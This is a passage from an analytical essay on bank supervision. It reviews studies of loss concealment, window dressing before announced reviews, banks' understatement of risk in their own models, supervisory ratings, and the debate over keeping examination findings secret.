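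Costello and colleagues read this as evidence against the idea that strict regulators hold back for fear that bad news will destabilise banks. They take even a small restatement to mean that the regulator found a material error and made the bank fix it. This assumes that strict regulators find more errors, when they may only take a gloomier view of the same loans. The timing partly supports them. Chicago Booth reports that the effect became statistically significant in 2007, when the first signs of the housing crisis appeared, and weakened after 2008, when even lenient regulators had become more watchful. This suggests that the strict regulators recognised real problems earlier than the lenient ones did.

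*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential examination dates to track, month by month, when banks revised their reported net income or capital. The data cover more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023 of about 10,000 banks, about 550 of which failed. The data on revisions start in 2007. The chance of a revision rose slightly in the two months before an examination, jumped in the month it began and just afterwards, and returned to normal about six months later.

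In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its capital down, compared with 7% for all banks, and about a 3% chance of revising it up. Over the five years before failure, the typical failing bank's ratio of capital to assets fell by about nine percentage points, and about four of those points came from revisions to earlier filings. Anyone relying on the original filings would have missed much of the decline while it was happening.

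These corrections also affected what supervisors could do. Under a procedure called prompt corrective action, US law restricts a bank more and more severely as its reported capital falls below set thresholds. A bank can avoid these restrictions by understating its losses. Correia and colleagues observe that supervisors make enforcement legally possible by getting a bank's accounts corrected. A weak bank therefore has a strong reason to resist a restatement, and a supervisor who wants to intervene has a reason to insist on one.

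Another timetable makes it possible to separate the examiner's influence from the bank's condition. Some small state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners, and the federal ones tend to be tougher. Banks whose last examination before the crisis was led by the state were due a federal one soon after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. These banks looked much like those due a state examination, so the schedule assigned tougher examiners more or less at random.

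In a sample of about 3,600 banks, those that drew a federal examination early in the crisis had composite ratings that averaged 0.22 worse through 2013. They were 1.3 percentage points more likely to revise net income down, compared with an average of 4.7%, and 0.7 points more likely to raise provisions, compared with an average of 2.7%. They also reported slightly less capital, even though they had paid out less in dividends. Correia and colleagues conclude that the banks not examined early must have been overstating their capital. That is plausible when property prices were collapsing, but the gap shows only that the two groups valued their loans differently, and it would look the same if tough examiners had made banks write off too much.

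Later losses could in principle show whether tougher supervision makes banks' accounts more accurate. Among the 116 banks in the sample that failed, those with tougher supervision cost the Deposit Insurance Fund less, by about 9% of their assets, which might mean that their accounts were more accurate. But the estimate is imprecise, and there are other possible explanations. Tougher supervisors also closed banks more than a year earlier, made them keep more of their profits, and may have closed some that were in better shape to begin with.

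### Concealment or a stricter opinion

When examiners make a bank raise its allowance, the bank may have hidden a loss, avoided looking for one, made an honest mistake, or held a reasonable view that the examiners did not share. The restatement looks much the same in all four cases, but only hiding a loss or avoiding an easy check counts as distortion in the sense used here.

Gopalan, Imdieke and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on External Assurance in Bank Monitoring*, describe a case in which examiners' judgement seems to have changed more than the loans did. From 2006, US banks with assets between $500 million and $1 billion no longer had to hire outside auditors to check their internal controls over financial reporting. Examiners who had relied on those checks had to do more of the work themselves. Using data from 2000 to 2010, the researchers compared these banks with smaller ones, which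 had never needed the audit.

The study used two measures of bad loans: loans 30 to 89 days overdue, which are largely determined by payment dates, and non-accrual loans, on which a bank stops counting unpaid interest as income. A bank generally has to classify a loan as non-accrual once it is 90 days overdue, but should do so earlier if, in its judgement, the borrower is unlikely to repay in full. Non-accrual loans at the affected banks rose by about 0.2% of assets, or 29% of the average level, while overdue loans did not change significantly. If borrowers' finances had been getting worse, overdue loans should have risen too. The increase in non-accrual loans was largest around targeted examinations, which often concentrate on controls and which now lasted about ten days longer.

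Banks reported more bad loans, with no clear sign that their borrowers were paying less reliably. Examiners may have judged the same evidence more strictly, or they may have looked at loans that auditors had been accepting with little scrutiny. Gopalan and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the examiners became more accurate. The timing also makes the result harder to interpret, because the effect took at least two years to appear and the financial crisis had begun by then. When they compared the affected banks with banks of $1 billion to $1.5 billion, non-accrual loans were higher only around targeted examinations.

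Evidence from Italy points more towards concealment, or at least towards banks that preferred not to look for losses. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) examines unannounced inspections of small mutual banks. Each year the Bank of Italy draws up a list of eligible banks, and an unpublished algorithm picks which of them to inspect. The researchers found no significant differences before the inspections between the banks it picked and the other eligible banks. Because the inspections are unannounced, banks cannot adjust their books beforehand.

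Within a quarter of an inspection, non-performing loans at inspected banks rose by about 3.6% and provisions by 3.8%, compared with eligible banks that were not inspected. Inspectors can order a bank to reclassify a loan, so a sudden increase does not amount to an admission by the bank that it had underreported losses. But these non-performing loans were mainly to borrowers who were insolvent or close to it, and classifying such loans takes less judgment than classifying loans whose repayment is merely in doubt.

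Inspected banks cut their credit to the firms behind the reclassified loans by about 66% relative to uninspected banks that lent to the same firms. If bad news about the borrowers had caused the cut, the uninspected banks should have reacted to it too. Weak firms were later more likely to go out of business in places where inspected banks had provided more of the credit. That fits the inspectors' low opinion of these firms, though losing a lender can also close a firm that might have survived.

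Passalacqua and colleagues conclude that, without inspections, banks tend to misreport losses. Their results are stronger evidence for this than the US restatements because the inspections were unexpected and close to random. But the results do not show what the bankers believed beforehand. Some may have known that a borrower could not repay, and others may not have opened the loan file for a year.

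*Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk*, a June 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, examines property lending by large euro area banks. Inspectors who visited 22 banks in 2021 and 2022 often found collateral values out of line with the market and valuation reports that had not been properly updated. Tarrow's missing appraisal is a smaller example of the same kind of problem. After the inspections, provisions rose relative to non-performing property loans and stayed higher for at least eight quarters. After desk-based reviews of other banks, the increase faded within two quarters. Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis present these results as associations because supervisors chose which banks to inspect according to risk. They also cannot separate provisions that supervisors demanded from those that banks made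 because their attitude to risk had changed.

### Forced correction and voluntary disclosure

The difference between forced correction and voluntary disclosure matters for any policy meant to encourage candour. In a forced correction, a supervisor finds a problem and requires the bank to amend its figures. In voluntary disclosure, the bank amends them or tells the supervisor before anyone asks. Both can leave the accounts equally accurate, but a forced correction comes later, takes examiners' time, and covers only what they happen to find. Being made to correct the figures for one group of loans also does not by itself make a bank more willing to disclose problems with others.

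Revision data mix forced corrections with voluntary disclosure. The clearest sign of forced correction is the jump in revisions after an examination begins, especially since Correia and colleagues found a bigger jump after federal examinations than after state ones at banks on the alternating timetable. They cannot tell, however, whether examiners only brought forward revisions that banks would have made anyway or also caused new ones. The small rise in the two months before an examination looks more like disclosure by the bank, though it is barely voluntary if the bank expects examiners to find the problem. Jo and colleagues describe something similar in Europe, where some banks start fixing weaknesses straight after the opening meeting, well before the inspectors report.

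None of this evidence measures how much underreporting the fear of scrutiny causes, because restatements reveal only the errors that somebody caught. Suppose 10 of every 100 banks understate their losses and examiners catch 60% of them, so that 6 restate. If 20 understate and hide the losses well enough that examiners catch only 30%, 6 still restate. A harsher trigger could therefore double the number of banks that understate without changing the restatement rate. If 20 banks understated and examiners still caught 60%, 12 would restate, and a researcher might report that examinations had become more effective at correcting accounts.

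A helpful test would compare banks with similar losses and a similar chance of discovery, but different consequences if examiners found something. The US and Italian studies mostly vary the examination itself, or the examiner. Replacing a state examiner with a federal one probably raises both the chance of discovery and the burden of the scrutiny that follows, which can push a bank in opposite directions in the reporting inequality. The study of tougher supervision during the crisis measures their combined effect on the accounts. It cannot show whether a tough examiner made a bank more or less willing to disclose losses before examiners found them.

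Some indirect evidence suggests that incentives affect how banks report losses. Gunther and Moore found that weak banks were more likely to need to revise their provisions upward. The banks that did so had an average previous rating of 2.23, compared with 1.56 for the rest. This is consistent with banks near a trigger hiding losses to avoid it. But weak banks also have more losses to misjudge, and they have investors and depositors to reassure as well as supervisors.

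*When losses turn into loans* (2019) provides more direct evidence of cause. In 2011 a subset of Portuguese banks faced an unexpected increase in capital requirements, which made reported losses harder to absorb. The study uses records of individual loans to detect banks that delayed reporting losses, so it does not depend on an examiner's opinion. The affected banks cut lending overall but shifted credit towards distressed firms whose losses they had already underreported. New credit can keep such a firm in business and let the bank avoid reporting the loss. The resulting misallocation of labour and capital accounted for an estimated 20% of the fall in Portuguese productivity in 2012. These findings suggest that some banks will lend more to troubled borrowers to avoid reporting losses when those losses become harder to absorb. However, the pressure came from a capital rule rather than the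 threat of more inspections, so the study supports a similar response to scrutiny only by analogy.

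## How banks respond to ratings and announced reviews

A bank that has just received a poor rating, or has heard that a review is coming, usually wants its next figures to look better. It can take less risk, move risk off its books until the supervisor finishes its examination, or keep the same assets and change how it calculates their risk. All three responses can look the same in the bank's filings.

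Supervisors often measure capital against risk-weighted assets. Each asset counts at a percentage that reflects its risk, so $1 of business lending might count in full and $1 of Treasury bills not at all. Suppose Tarrow has $3.2 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its $400 million of capital gives it a ratio of 12.5%. It wants to raise that ratio by the end of December. The table assumes Tarrow sells assets at book value. The last row also assumes the rules let it set its own risk weights, as they do for some larger banks.

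| What Tarrow does | Risk-weighted assets, 31 December | Capital ratio | Risk the following March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.2 billion | 12.5% | Unchanged |
| Sells $200 million of office loans and keeps the money in Treasury bills | $3.0 billion | 13.3% | Lower |
| Swaps $200 million of corporate bonds for Treasury bills in December and swaps back in January | $3.0 billion | 13.3% | Unchanged |
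| Halves its own risk weight on $400 million of loans | $3.0 billion | 13.3% | Unchanged |

A researcher cannot tell from the December ratio alone whether Tarrow has become safer. They would need other evidence, such as monthly records of the bank's holdings or the share of its loans that later went bad.

### After an unexpectedly tough rating

The effect of a rating is hard to isolate because a bank with a bad one is usually in trouble already, and if it then shrinks, that trouble may be the reason. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the part of a rating that a bank's known condition does not predict. It uses the Federal Reserve's confidential ratings from 25,245 examinations of 2,593 US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) between 2005 and 2023. These ratings run from 1 to 5, like CAMELS grades, but cover the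 whole group, including its non-bank businesses.

The researchers first predicted each rating from the company's previous rating, its size, its return on assets, and its equity, securities and loans as fractions of assets. These six measures account for 72.5% of the variation in ratings. Where a company filed fuller accounts or had publicly traded shares, they also used as many as 28 more measures, such as bad loans by type and the volatility of the share price. They then rounded the prediction to a whole grade and subtracted it from the grade the examiner gave. For example, a prediction of 2.2 rounds to 2, so if the examiner gives a 3, the rating is one grade tougher than predicted.

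Beyhaghi and colleagues interpret this departure as a mixture of what the examiner learned privately and how strictly the examiner judges. It also includes anything in the accounts that the model handles badly. The prediction uses the bank's previous rating, which is confidential, as well as public data. It therefore already reflects any weakness that examiners found years ago and still mark down, and the departure mostly reflects what has changed since that rating.

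If private information affects ratings, examiners' ratings should differ more from the predicted ratings where examiners can learn more of what isn't in the accounts. The average difference, in either direction, was 0.219 grades. It was 0.033 grades smaller when the examiner's office was more than 50 miles from the bank, 0.027 smaller when the examination took place off site, and 0.042 smaller when the company's shares were publicly traded.

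Examining off site reduced the departure by up to about 0.04 grades at privately held companies but made little difference at publicly traded ones. Investors, analysts and securities regulators have already drawn much information out of a publicly traded company, whereas an examiner may be the first outsider to question a private company's managers. The evidence for on-site work is weaker than the evidence for distance. Among banks whose examiner had changed, the distance effect remained but the off-site effect almost disappeared, perhaps because few of these banks had switched between on-site and off-site examinations. A larger departure is also not necessarily a more accurate one.

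Companies responded strongly to tough ratings. A year after a rating one grade worse than predicted, a company's total assets were 5.9% lower than they would otherwise have been, and loans were 2.1 percentage points lower as a share of assets. Equity, which averaged 9.7% of assets, was 0.3 points higher, and Tier 1 capital, which averaged 13.1% of risk-weighted assets, was 0.4 points higher. The results were similar after the researchers accounted for each examiner's habitual strictness.

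Capital ratios seem to have improved because the companies shrank. If a company with average equity shed 5.9% of its assets and kept the same equity, its ratio would rise by about 0.6 points, twice the actual increase. So these companies probably had slightly less equity in dollars, and considerably fewer assets, than they would otherwise have had.

This design can't fully show whether a bank became safer or only reported better figures, because the balance-sheet outcomes come from the companies' own reports. A fall in total assets is fairly hard to fake, and a smaller loan book leaves less to lose, unless the company sold its good loans and kept the bad ones. The equity ratio is easier to inflate, since a low allowance for loan losses raises it. The ratio of bad loans to assets did not change after tough ratings, which could mean that banks lent more carefully and also reported more of their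 old bad loans, or that they did neither.

Lenient ratings are harder to explain by examiners' private information. When an examiner rated a bank one grade better than predicted, its bad loans the following year were higher by 0.1 percentage points of assets, compared with an average of 1.3%. If examiners had learned something reassuring about these banks, bad loans should have been lower. Beyhaghi and colleagues suggest that leniency let risk build up. That explanation is plausible, but it makes these ratings look more like tolerance or error than superior knowledge.

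### The same bank under different examiners

A bank's reported figures also depend on who examines it. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) also used the alternating timetable of state and federal examinations. They found that federal supervisors downgraded the same bank almost twice as often as state supervisors, who undid some of this by upgrading more often.

The banks also reported worse asset quality, a lower return on assets and higher capital ratios under federal supervisors. Window dressing does not explain these differences, because a bank trying to look good would not report worse loans and lower profits. Admitting losses reduces capital, so the higher ratios must have come from something else, such as slower growth or smaller dividends. Part of the difference in asset quality is probably in how banks classify the same loans, since their borrowers'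 finances are unlikely to improve and worsen in step with the examination timetable.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors' leniency was associated with higher bank failure rates and lower repayment of government assistance. This favours the federal supervisors' tougher view, although states differ in other ways as well. In the 2012 version of *Inconsistent Regulators*, they wrote that industry influence over regulators and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences between federal and state supervisors. In the published version, they instead attributed the gap to the weight that regulators put on local economic conditions and, to some extent, to resources. They found no support for the claim that state supervisors were lenient with banks out of self-interest, for instance because they hoped to work for the banks later.

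Examiners within one agency also differ in strictness. In the Federal Reserve data, an examiner who had been one grade tougher than predicted at other banks was about a quarter of a grade tougher at the next one. Beyhaghi and colleagues found no sign that the agency sent its tougher examiners to banks with worse starting ratings. Strictness also varied over time. Leniency peaked during the financial crisis, when ratings averaged 0.28 grades more lenient than predicted. In 2014, they averaged 0.08 grades tougher than predicted.

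These differences could affect what banks disclose even if no examiner ever punished them for being candid. How burdensome scrutiny is for Tarrow depends partly on which examiner it gets. If a bank on the alternating timetable expects a lenient state examiner next year, it has a reason not to mention an awkward loan to this year's federal examiner.

### Before an announced review

On 23 October 2013 the European Central Bank (ECB) announced that it would review the assets of 130 banks as they stood on 31 December. Together the banks had about €22 trillion of assets. The announcement surprised investors, and bank shares fell that day. It also gave the banks an unusually clear opportunity to hide risk, because they had about ten weeks to change what reviewers would see.

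*Stressed Banks?* (Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) examined how German banks used that time. Records at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, listed each bank's bonds monthly and its larger loans quarterly. The study compared the banks under review with the 25 largest German banks that were not. It measured bonds at face value so that changes in market prices would not be counted as purchases or sales.

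By the end of December, the reviewed banks had increased their holdings of top-rated bonds, relative to lower-rated ones, by about 3.5% more than the other banks had. They had also shifted credit towards safer firms by about 2.6%. Together these relative shifts came to roughly €53 billion, or 29% of the reviewed banks' equity. The change was much larger for the riskiest bonds, which had both lower ratings and long maturities. The reviewed banks also reduced their bond holdings and lending overall.

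The review led banks to hide some risk temporarily and to give up other risk for longer. After it ended in July 2014, the reviewed banks' mix of bonds returned to what it had been before the announcement. Banks that belonged to Eurex, a large trading platform, ended up with relatively fewer safe bonds than they had started with. But the shift towards safer borrowers remained. A bank can sell a bond in December and buy a similar one in July, but once it has turned away a risky borrower, it may have to wait for another to apply.

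The bonds stayed in the financial system because investment funds bought them, especially funds that already held bonds issued by the reviewed banks and stood to lose if a fire sale hurt those banks. The change in lending hurt riskier firms that depended on reviewed banks. They could not replace the lost credit elsewhere, and their sales and employment were lower for more than three years, even at firms that had been highly productive.

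The shift does not seem to be something large banks do every December. Abbassi and colleagues found a comparable shift at the end of 2015, the reporting date for the ECB's 2016 stress test, but not at the end of 2012 or 2014, when no such reporting date applied. The reviewed banks were far larger than the others, averaging €182 billion of assets against €2 billion, but the results were similar, and somewhat larger, among banks near the €30 billion size limit that largely determined which German banks the ECB reviewed.

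The banks' filings were accurate, because they did own the safer bonds on 31 December, but that day was not typical. Penalties for misreporting therefore do not stop window dressing. It is cheap when the date is fixed, because a bank gives up the income from riskier bonds for only a few months. A supervisor can make it more expensive by asking for averages over a longer period, or prevent it by choosing a date that has already passed. The Italian inspections described earlier avoided the problem because they were unannounced.

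### When a bank calculates its own risk

Holding safer bonds for a few months costs a bank some income, but changing a risk estimate can cost almost nothing. Some banks use their own models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and that estimate determines how much capital the rules require. If the rules require capital equal to 8% of risk-weighted assets, cutting the risk weight on a $10 million loan from 100% to 50% reduces the requirement from $800,000 to $400,000.

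Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used Germany's staged introduction of this approach to study its effect on individual loans. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more where they had more to gain. An earlier version, published by the ECB, estimated that default rates exceeded the banks' predictions by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For example, if a bank expected 2% of a group of loans to default, 2.5% to 3% did. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often than other loans, even though they had lower risk weights.

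A bank can also make honest errors in its model, especially if it uses data from good years and a recession follows. But honest errors should not be larger where understating risk saves the bank more capital. Behn and colleagues also found higher interest rates on loans made under the new approach. This is unusually good evidence of what the banks believed, because it suggests they were charging borrowers for risk that their regulatory estimates left out.

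The finding also affects how to read the evidence on the ECB review, because Abbassi and colleagues sorted borrowers into safe and risky using banks' own default estimates, averaged across lenders. Averaging limits the influence of any one bank but does not remove a bias that many banks share. Their bond results do not have this problem because they rely on outside ratings.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower. They used syndicated loans, in which several banks lend together and each makes its own estimate. Banks with less capital reported lower estimates. This pattern remained after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between banks, so it does not simply reflect some banks always being more optimistic than others.

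Banks have similar incentives when they report trading risk. Value at risk, or VaR, estimates how much a bank could lose on its trading positions on a very bad day. A one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99% level means the bank expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in 100, or about 2.5 days a year. Houben (2018), in a digest also called *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, explains that a bank can base the figure on past results or on a model with assumptions about volatility. It can therefore lower the figure by choosing a calm period or assuming low volatility. Regulators often rely on the bank's figure because the business is too complex for them to repeat the analysis.

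Later trading results provide a check, because if a bank reports too low a VaR, its losses will exceed that figure too often. If the correct figure is $10 million, the bank reports $8 million, and daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed the reported figure on about eight days a year instead of 2.5.

In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) used such breaches to look for underreporting by banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Banks had substantially more breaches in the quarter after their equity capital fell. In the first draft, from November 2014, a fall of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) was associated with three times as many breaches. Breaches were especially frequent when the financial system was under stress and at banks with larger trading operations. In a 2016 draft, they concluded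 that banks' own risk measures are least informative when they matter most.

A count of breaches is better evidence than a restatement in one respect, because it does not depend on an examiner's opinion. But it does not prove intent, since a turbulent market could reduce a bank's capital and then cause breaches in the next quarter even if the bank had built its model honestly.

In a later review of research on model-based rules, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) point to the advantages of simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. Tarrow's leverage ratio would be 10% even if the bank halved a risk weight. But the $12 million missing from its allowance would still overstate the ratio. A leverage ratio also doesn't improve when a bank chooses safer assets.

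### Thresholds and predictable grades

A sharp threshold increases the reward for a small misstatement. Reporting a slightly better capital ratio changes little for Tarrow if it is comfortably rated 2, but might save an acquisition if it is about to be downgraded to 3. The bank also knows how much improvement it needs and can stop once it reaches the threshold.

Begley and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, the expected benefit of underreporting trading risk jumps at a certain point. Market turbulence should not produce more underreporting on the side of that point where the benefit is larger, so a difference there suggests that banks are responding to the incentive. Begley and colleagues report that this test supports a causal link between saving capital and underreporting. Behn and colleagues' results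 suggest that underreporting does not depend on such a threshold, however, since German banks underreported more as the gains from doing so increased.

Thresholds can also lead banks to report losses sooner. Gopalan (2022), in *The effects of ratings disclosure by bank regulators*, studied what banks did when regulators began privately telling them their own ratings. The banks made provisions for bad loans sooner, especially banks below key rating thresholds and banks in states with little competition. Earlier provisions reduce reported profit, so these banks were not simply making their accounts look better. Banks with deficient ratings also cut commercial lending and moved assets into cash.

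This fits the prediction that a bank has less to lose by admitting problems once it has crossed a trigger. Such a bank may also need to convince its supervisor that it has changed, or examiners may have pressed it harder once they could discuss the grade openly. According to Brookings' *Why bank regulators should make their secret ratings public*, later research did not find that telling banks their ratings weakened supervision, as opponents had feared it would.

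A supervisor could make thresholds harder to target by relying more on examiners' judgement, since a bank cannot easily work out which figure will protect its grade. But similar banks would then get different grades depending on the examiner. The revision of CAMELS relies less on judgement, so grades may become more consistent but also easier to predict.

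## Whether secrecy makes banks more candid with examiners

A bad rating can stop Tarrow from making an acquisition and bring examiners back sooner, but the bank is not allowed to tell its depositors its rating. Supervisors defend this secrecy mainly by arguing that publicity could start a run on a bank, and that bankers speak more openly when depositors, rivals and people suing the bank will not hear what they say. If the second claim is right, secrecy offsets some of the distortion that closer scrutiny causes.

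### What the law keeps secret

Confidential supervisory information includes ratings, examination reports, letters between a bank and its supervisor, and many other documents that either side prepares for supervision. Under the OCC's existing rule, Tarrow may share this information with its own directors, employees, lawyers and auditors, and with some consultants. Tarrow generally needs the OCC's permission to share it with anyone else.

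A federal criminal statute forbids examiners from disclosing what they find. Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act also lets their agencies refuse public requests for records "contained in or related to" reports on a bank's examination, operations or condition. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act (2022), the exemption's two purposes are to prevent bank runs and to secure banks' cooperation. The guide also quotes a federal appeals court that described the exemption as "absolute protection" for such reports.

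The law on secrecy is weaker for bankers themselves. Tahyar (2018), in *Are Banking Regulators Special?*, points out that no federal statute explicitly forbids a bank to reveal its own rating. The agencies instead claim that examination reports are government property, so a bank that publishes one risks prosecution for theft. Gannon, Steele and Tahyar, in *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows*, found that the agencies put the property claim into their rules in 1967 without explaining it, and that the OCC first cited the theft statute in 1974. They also argue that the claim no longer holds after *Kelly v. United States* (2020), in which the Supreme Court distinguished the government's interests as a regulator from its interests as a property owner.

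The bank examination privilege, which judges developed, protects the same material in lawsuits. Suppose Tarrow's shareholders sue the bank for misleading them about the office loans and demand its examination report. The OCC can object, and Tarrow cannot give up the privilege on the agency's behalf. But courts sometimes override the privilege. The rule that the OCC (2026) proposed in August would let a bank hand over the material under a federal court order, provided the agency had a chance to oppose the order.

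Under the proposal, a business plan on Tarrow's own computers would not count as confidential supervisory information, but the copy that Tarrow sent to its examiners would. If a loan officer tells an examiner that the office loans will lose $20 million, the shareholders may never see the examiner's note of the conversation, but the OCC's restrictions will not keep them from seeing a memo she writes for the bank's own use that says the same thing. Secrecy may therefore make staff more willing to talk to examiners without making them more willing to write things down.

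### The supervisors' case

Examiners want to hear about a weak loan before the borrower defaults, when the bank's view may still turn out to be wrong. If Tarrow's loan officer expected her remarks to reach the newspapers, she might answer only the question she was asked, or have a lawyer answer it. The OCC argues that supervision depends on a candid exchange. It says uncontrolled disclosure could drive away a bank's customers, investors and business partners, which would make banks wary of sharing anything that might provoke a bad public reaction.

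Supervisors also worry about the candour of their own staff. In 1995 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on how agencies should work, reviewed Exemption 8 with the help of a report by the law professor Roy Schotland, *Reexamining the Freedom of Information Act's Exemption 8*. ACUS's *Application and Modification of Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act* (1995) records the regulators' fear that examiners would write less frankly if outsiders could read their reports. They worried most about preliminary data and conclusions, so the argument is stronger for working notes and conversations than for a final grade, which the examiner has had time to check.

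ACUS largely accepted this case for banks that are still open, but recommended releasing the examination reports and ratings of banks that had failed. It thought the concern about candour was much weaker for failed banks, because they have no depositors left to frighten and no continuing relationship with their examiners. It urged agencies to try releasing the reports of large failed banks and see whether any harm followed. Courts, however, have protected the records of closed banks too, to encourage frank cooperation. The courts have a point, since a banker decides how much to say while the bank is open. The managers most likely to expect publication under ACUS's scheme would be those who thought their bank might fail, and examiners most need to hear from them.

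### The cost that publicity adds

In the earlier comparison, Tarrow weighed the cost of reporting its shortfall, *d* + *s*, against the expected cost of hiding it, *p*(*d* + *t* + *f*). If the supervisor publishes what it learns, Tarrow also faces a market cost, *m*, as depositors demand higher interest or leave. It pays *m* whether it reports the problem or examiners find it, so it now reports only if

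*d* + *s* + *m* < *p*(*d* + *t* + *f* + *m*).

Publicity adds *m* to the cost of reporting but only a fraction of it, *pm*, to the cost of hiding. The table starts from the case in which Tarrow was willing to report, where scrutiny after a report costs $2 million, and adds a market cost of $2 million. Table figures are in millions of dollars.

| Terms | Report | Know and hide | Not look |
|---|---|---|---|
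| Findings stay secret | 3 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Findings become public | 5 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Public, and the penalty for concealment rises from 5 to 8 | 5 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Public, and the chance of discovery rises from 0.3 to 0.4 | 5 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

With these figures, Tarrow will hide the problem if the market cost is above about $860,000. *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) makes the same argument in words, summarising a 2008 article by Prescott. It adds that the market's reaction matters little to a healthy bank and most to a weak one, so publicity would cut off information just when the supervisor needed it.

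Secrecy removes *m* but leaves *s*, the burden of dealing with the supervisor. At the original *s* of 4, Tarrow hides the problem even if no outsider would ever learn of it. Tahyar illustrates how heavy this burden can be. Banks cannot expand while a consent order (a formal agreement with the regulator to fix a problem) is pending, so they spend directors' time and technology budgets on even trivial compliance concerns. They seldom appeal against a rating, partly because the agency that gave it also decides the appeal. A banker who is confident that depositors will never hear what she says may still keep quiet because the examiner will hear it. Aviation regulators also try to reduce the burden of dealing with the supervisor, by shielding some people from punishment when they report safety problems.

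Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt reply in *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that Prescott's model leaves out the benefits of publicity. Where publicity has benefits, Mehran and Spatt would publish the information and raise the penalties for banks that mislead their examiners. The third row of the table shows that this can work for a loss the bank already knows about, but a heavier penalty for concealment still does nothing about a loss the bank has avoided discovering. Publicity also widens the gap between reporting a loss and not looking for one from 0.9 to 2.3.

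Mehran and Spatt offer a better answer, claiming that investors would produce more information of their own if they could see the ratings. If analysts asked sharper questions about Tarrow's office loans, examiners might be more likely to discover the shortfall. Tarrow would again do better to report the shortfall than to hide it once *p* exceeds 5/14, or about 36%. So in this example, publicity would not discourage the reporting of known losses if it raised the chance of discovery by six percentage points. Nobody seems to have measured whether publicity has that effect.

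### Why a bank may not publish a good rating

A compromise might be to keep the supervisor silent and let each bank decide whether to publish its own rating. Prescott and Slivinski argue that this would end in much the same place as compulsory disclosure. Suppose five banks have ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and investors treat any bank that says nothing as average for the silent group:

- If all five are silent, investors treat each as a 3. The banks rated 1 and 2 gain by publishing.
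- The three that remain silent now average 4, so the bank rated 3 publishes.
- The last two average 4.5, so the bank rated 4 publishes.
- Only the bank rated 5 is still silent, and its silence gives it away.

Economists call this unravelling. It explains why a supervisor who wants secrecy has to impose it even on banks with nothing to hide. If Tarrow could publish its rating, and published a 2 this year but nothing next year, investors would guess that the rating had worsened to 3. Tarrow's managers would know this when they decided what to tell their examiners, so permission to publish would bring back the market cost that secrecy removes.

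The argument assumes that banks can't forge a rating, that investors know every bank has one, and that publishing has no downside. In practice, unravelling may stop partway. A bank rated 2 might stay silent because publishing once would commit it to publishing later downgrades, and weaker banks could then stay silent too without investors inferring that their ratings are worse.

In a partial example that Tahyar describes, the Federal Reserve treats a parent company's failure to be well managed as confidential. In a study of 60 parent companies with wider financial powers between 2005 and 2017, nearly all disclosed that they were well capitalized, but many did not disclose whether they were well managed. An investor might reasonably have suspected that those companies were not well managed, though some were probably just being careful with supervisory information.

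### The case for disclosure

Critics of secrecy mostly accept that some conversations should stay private, but they object that the rules cover far more than conversations and often benefit supervisors most. Peter Conti-Brown, a historian of bank supervision, argues in Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information* (2019) that consumers do not learn about abusive practices that examiners have found, and that investors buy bank shares without information that would be material at any other kind of company. Secrecy also hurts well-run banks, because they can't use a good examination to win investors' trust. Researchers have been refused even records more than a century old, and some records have been deliberately destroyed.

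He sets out three possible reforms. The most extreme is to abolish confidential supervisory information. The second is to publish parts of it, such as ratings or redacted examination reports. The mildest is to preserve all of it and release it after a delay, as the Federal Reserve does with its interest-rate deliberations after five years. A delay would still protect most candour, since bankers have little reason to fear what depositors will learn long after the problem has been fixed or the bank has failed. But it would do little for investors, who need the information at the time.

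Mehran and Spatt want ratings published promptly because they think supervisors downgrade banks too late. They report, from conversations with supervisors, that examiners fear being wrong and expect the bank's managers, and sometimes their own superiors, to challenge them if they lower a rating without overwhelming evidence. Supervisors of large banks may warn of a downgrade, sometimes more than once, instead of making it. Publishing ratings would force them to justify the delay. But it could also make examiners hesitate longer, because a public downgrade might start a run.

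Mehran and Spatt say the danger of runs is probably a myth, and point to leaks that did not disturb the markets. One leak in 2024 indicated that the OCC had given 11 of 22 large banks a rating of 3 for operational risk and governance. That leak is weak evidence about what would happen if ratings became public, because depositors cannot tell from a count of banks which one to leave.

A more basic problem is that little evidence is available to test the claim about candour. A researcher would need to know what bankers told examiners and what they held back, but that information is confidential, so few people outside the agencies can study it. The researcher would also need to compare banks that face publicity with similar banks that do not, but such a comparison is barely possible because secrecy applies to every bank. The research on telling banks their own ratings cannot show how publicity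 affects candour, because that change did not reveal the ratings to depositors.

### When enforcement orders became public

The closest thing to a test of publicity came in 1989, when Congress responded to a wave of savings and loan failures by passing the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act. The act required regulators to publish their enforcement orders, but examination reports and ratings stayed secret. In *Observing Enforcement*, Kleymenova and Tomy (2022) compared orders from before and after the change. For the earlier period, they used public documents that recorded the end of an order, plus orders from 1983 and 1984 that they collected by hand from the National Archives. The later orders date from 1989 to 1997.

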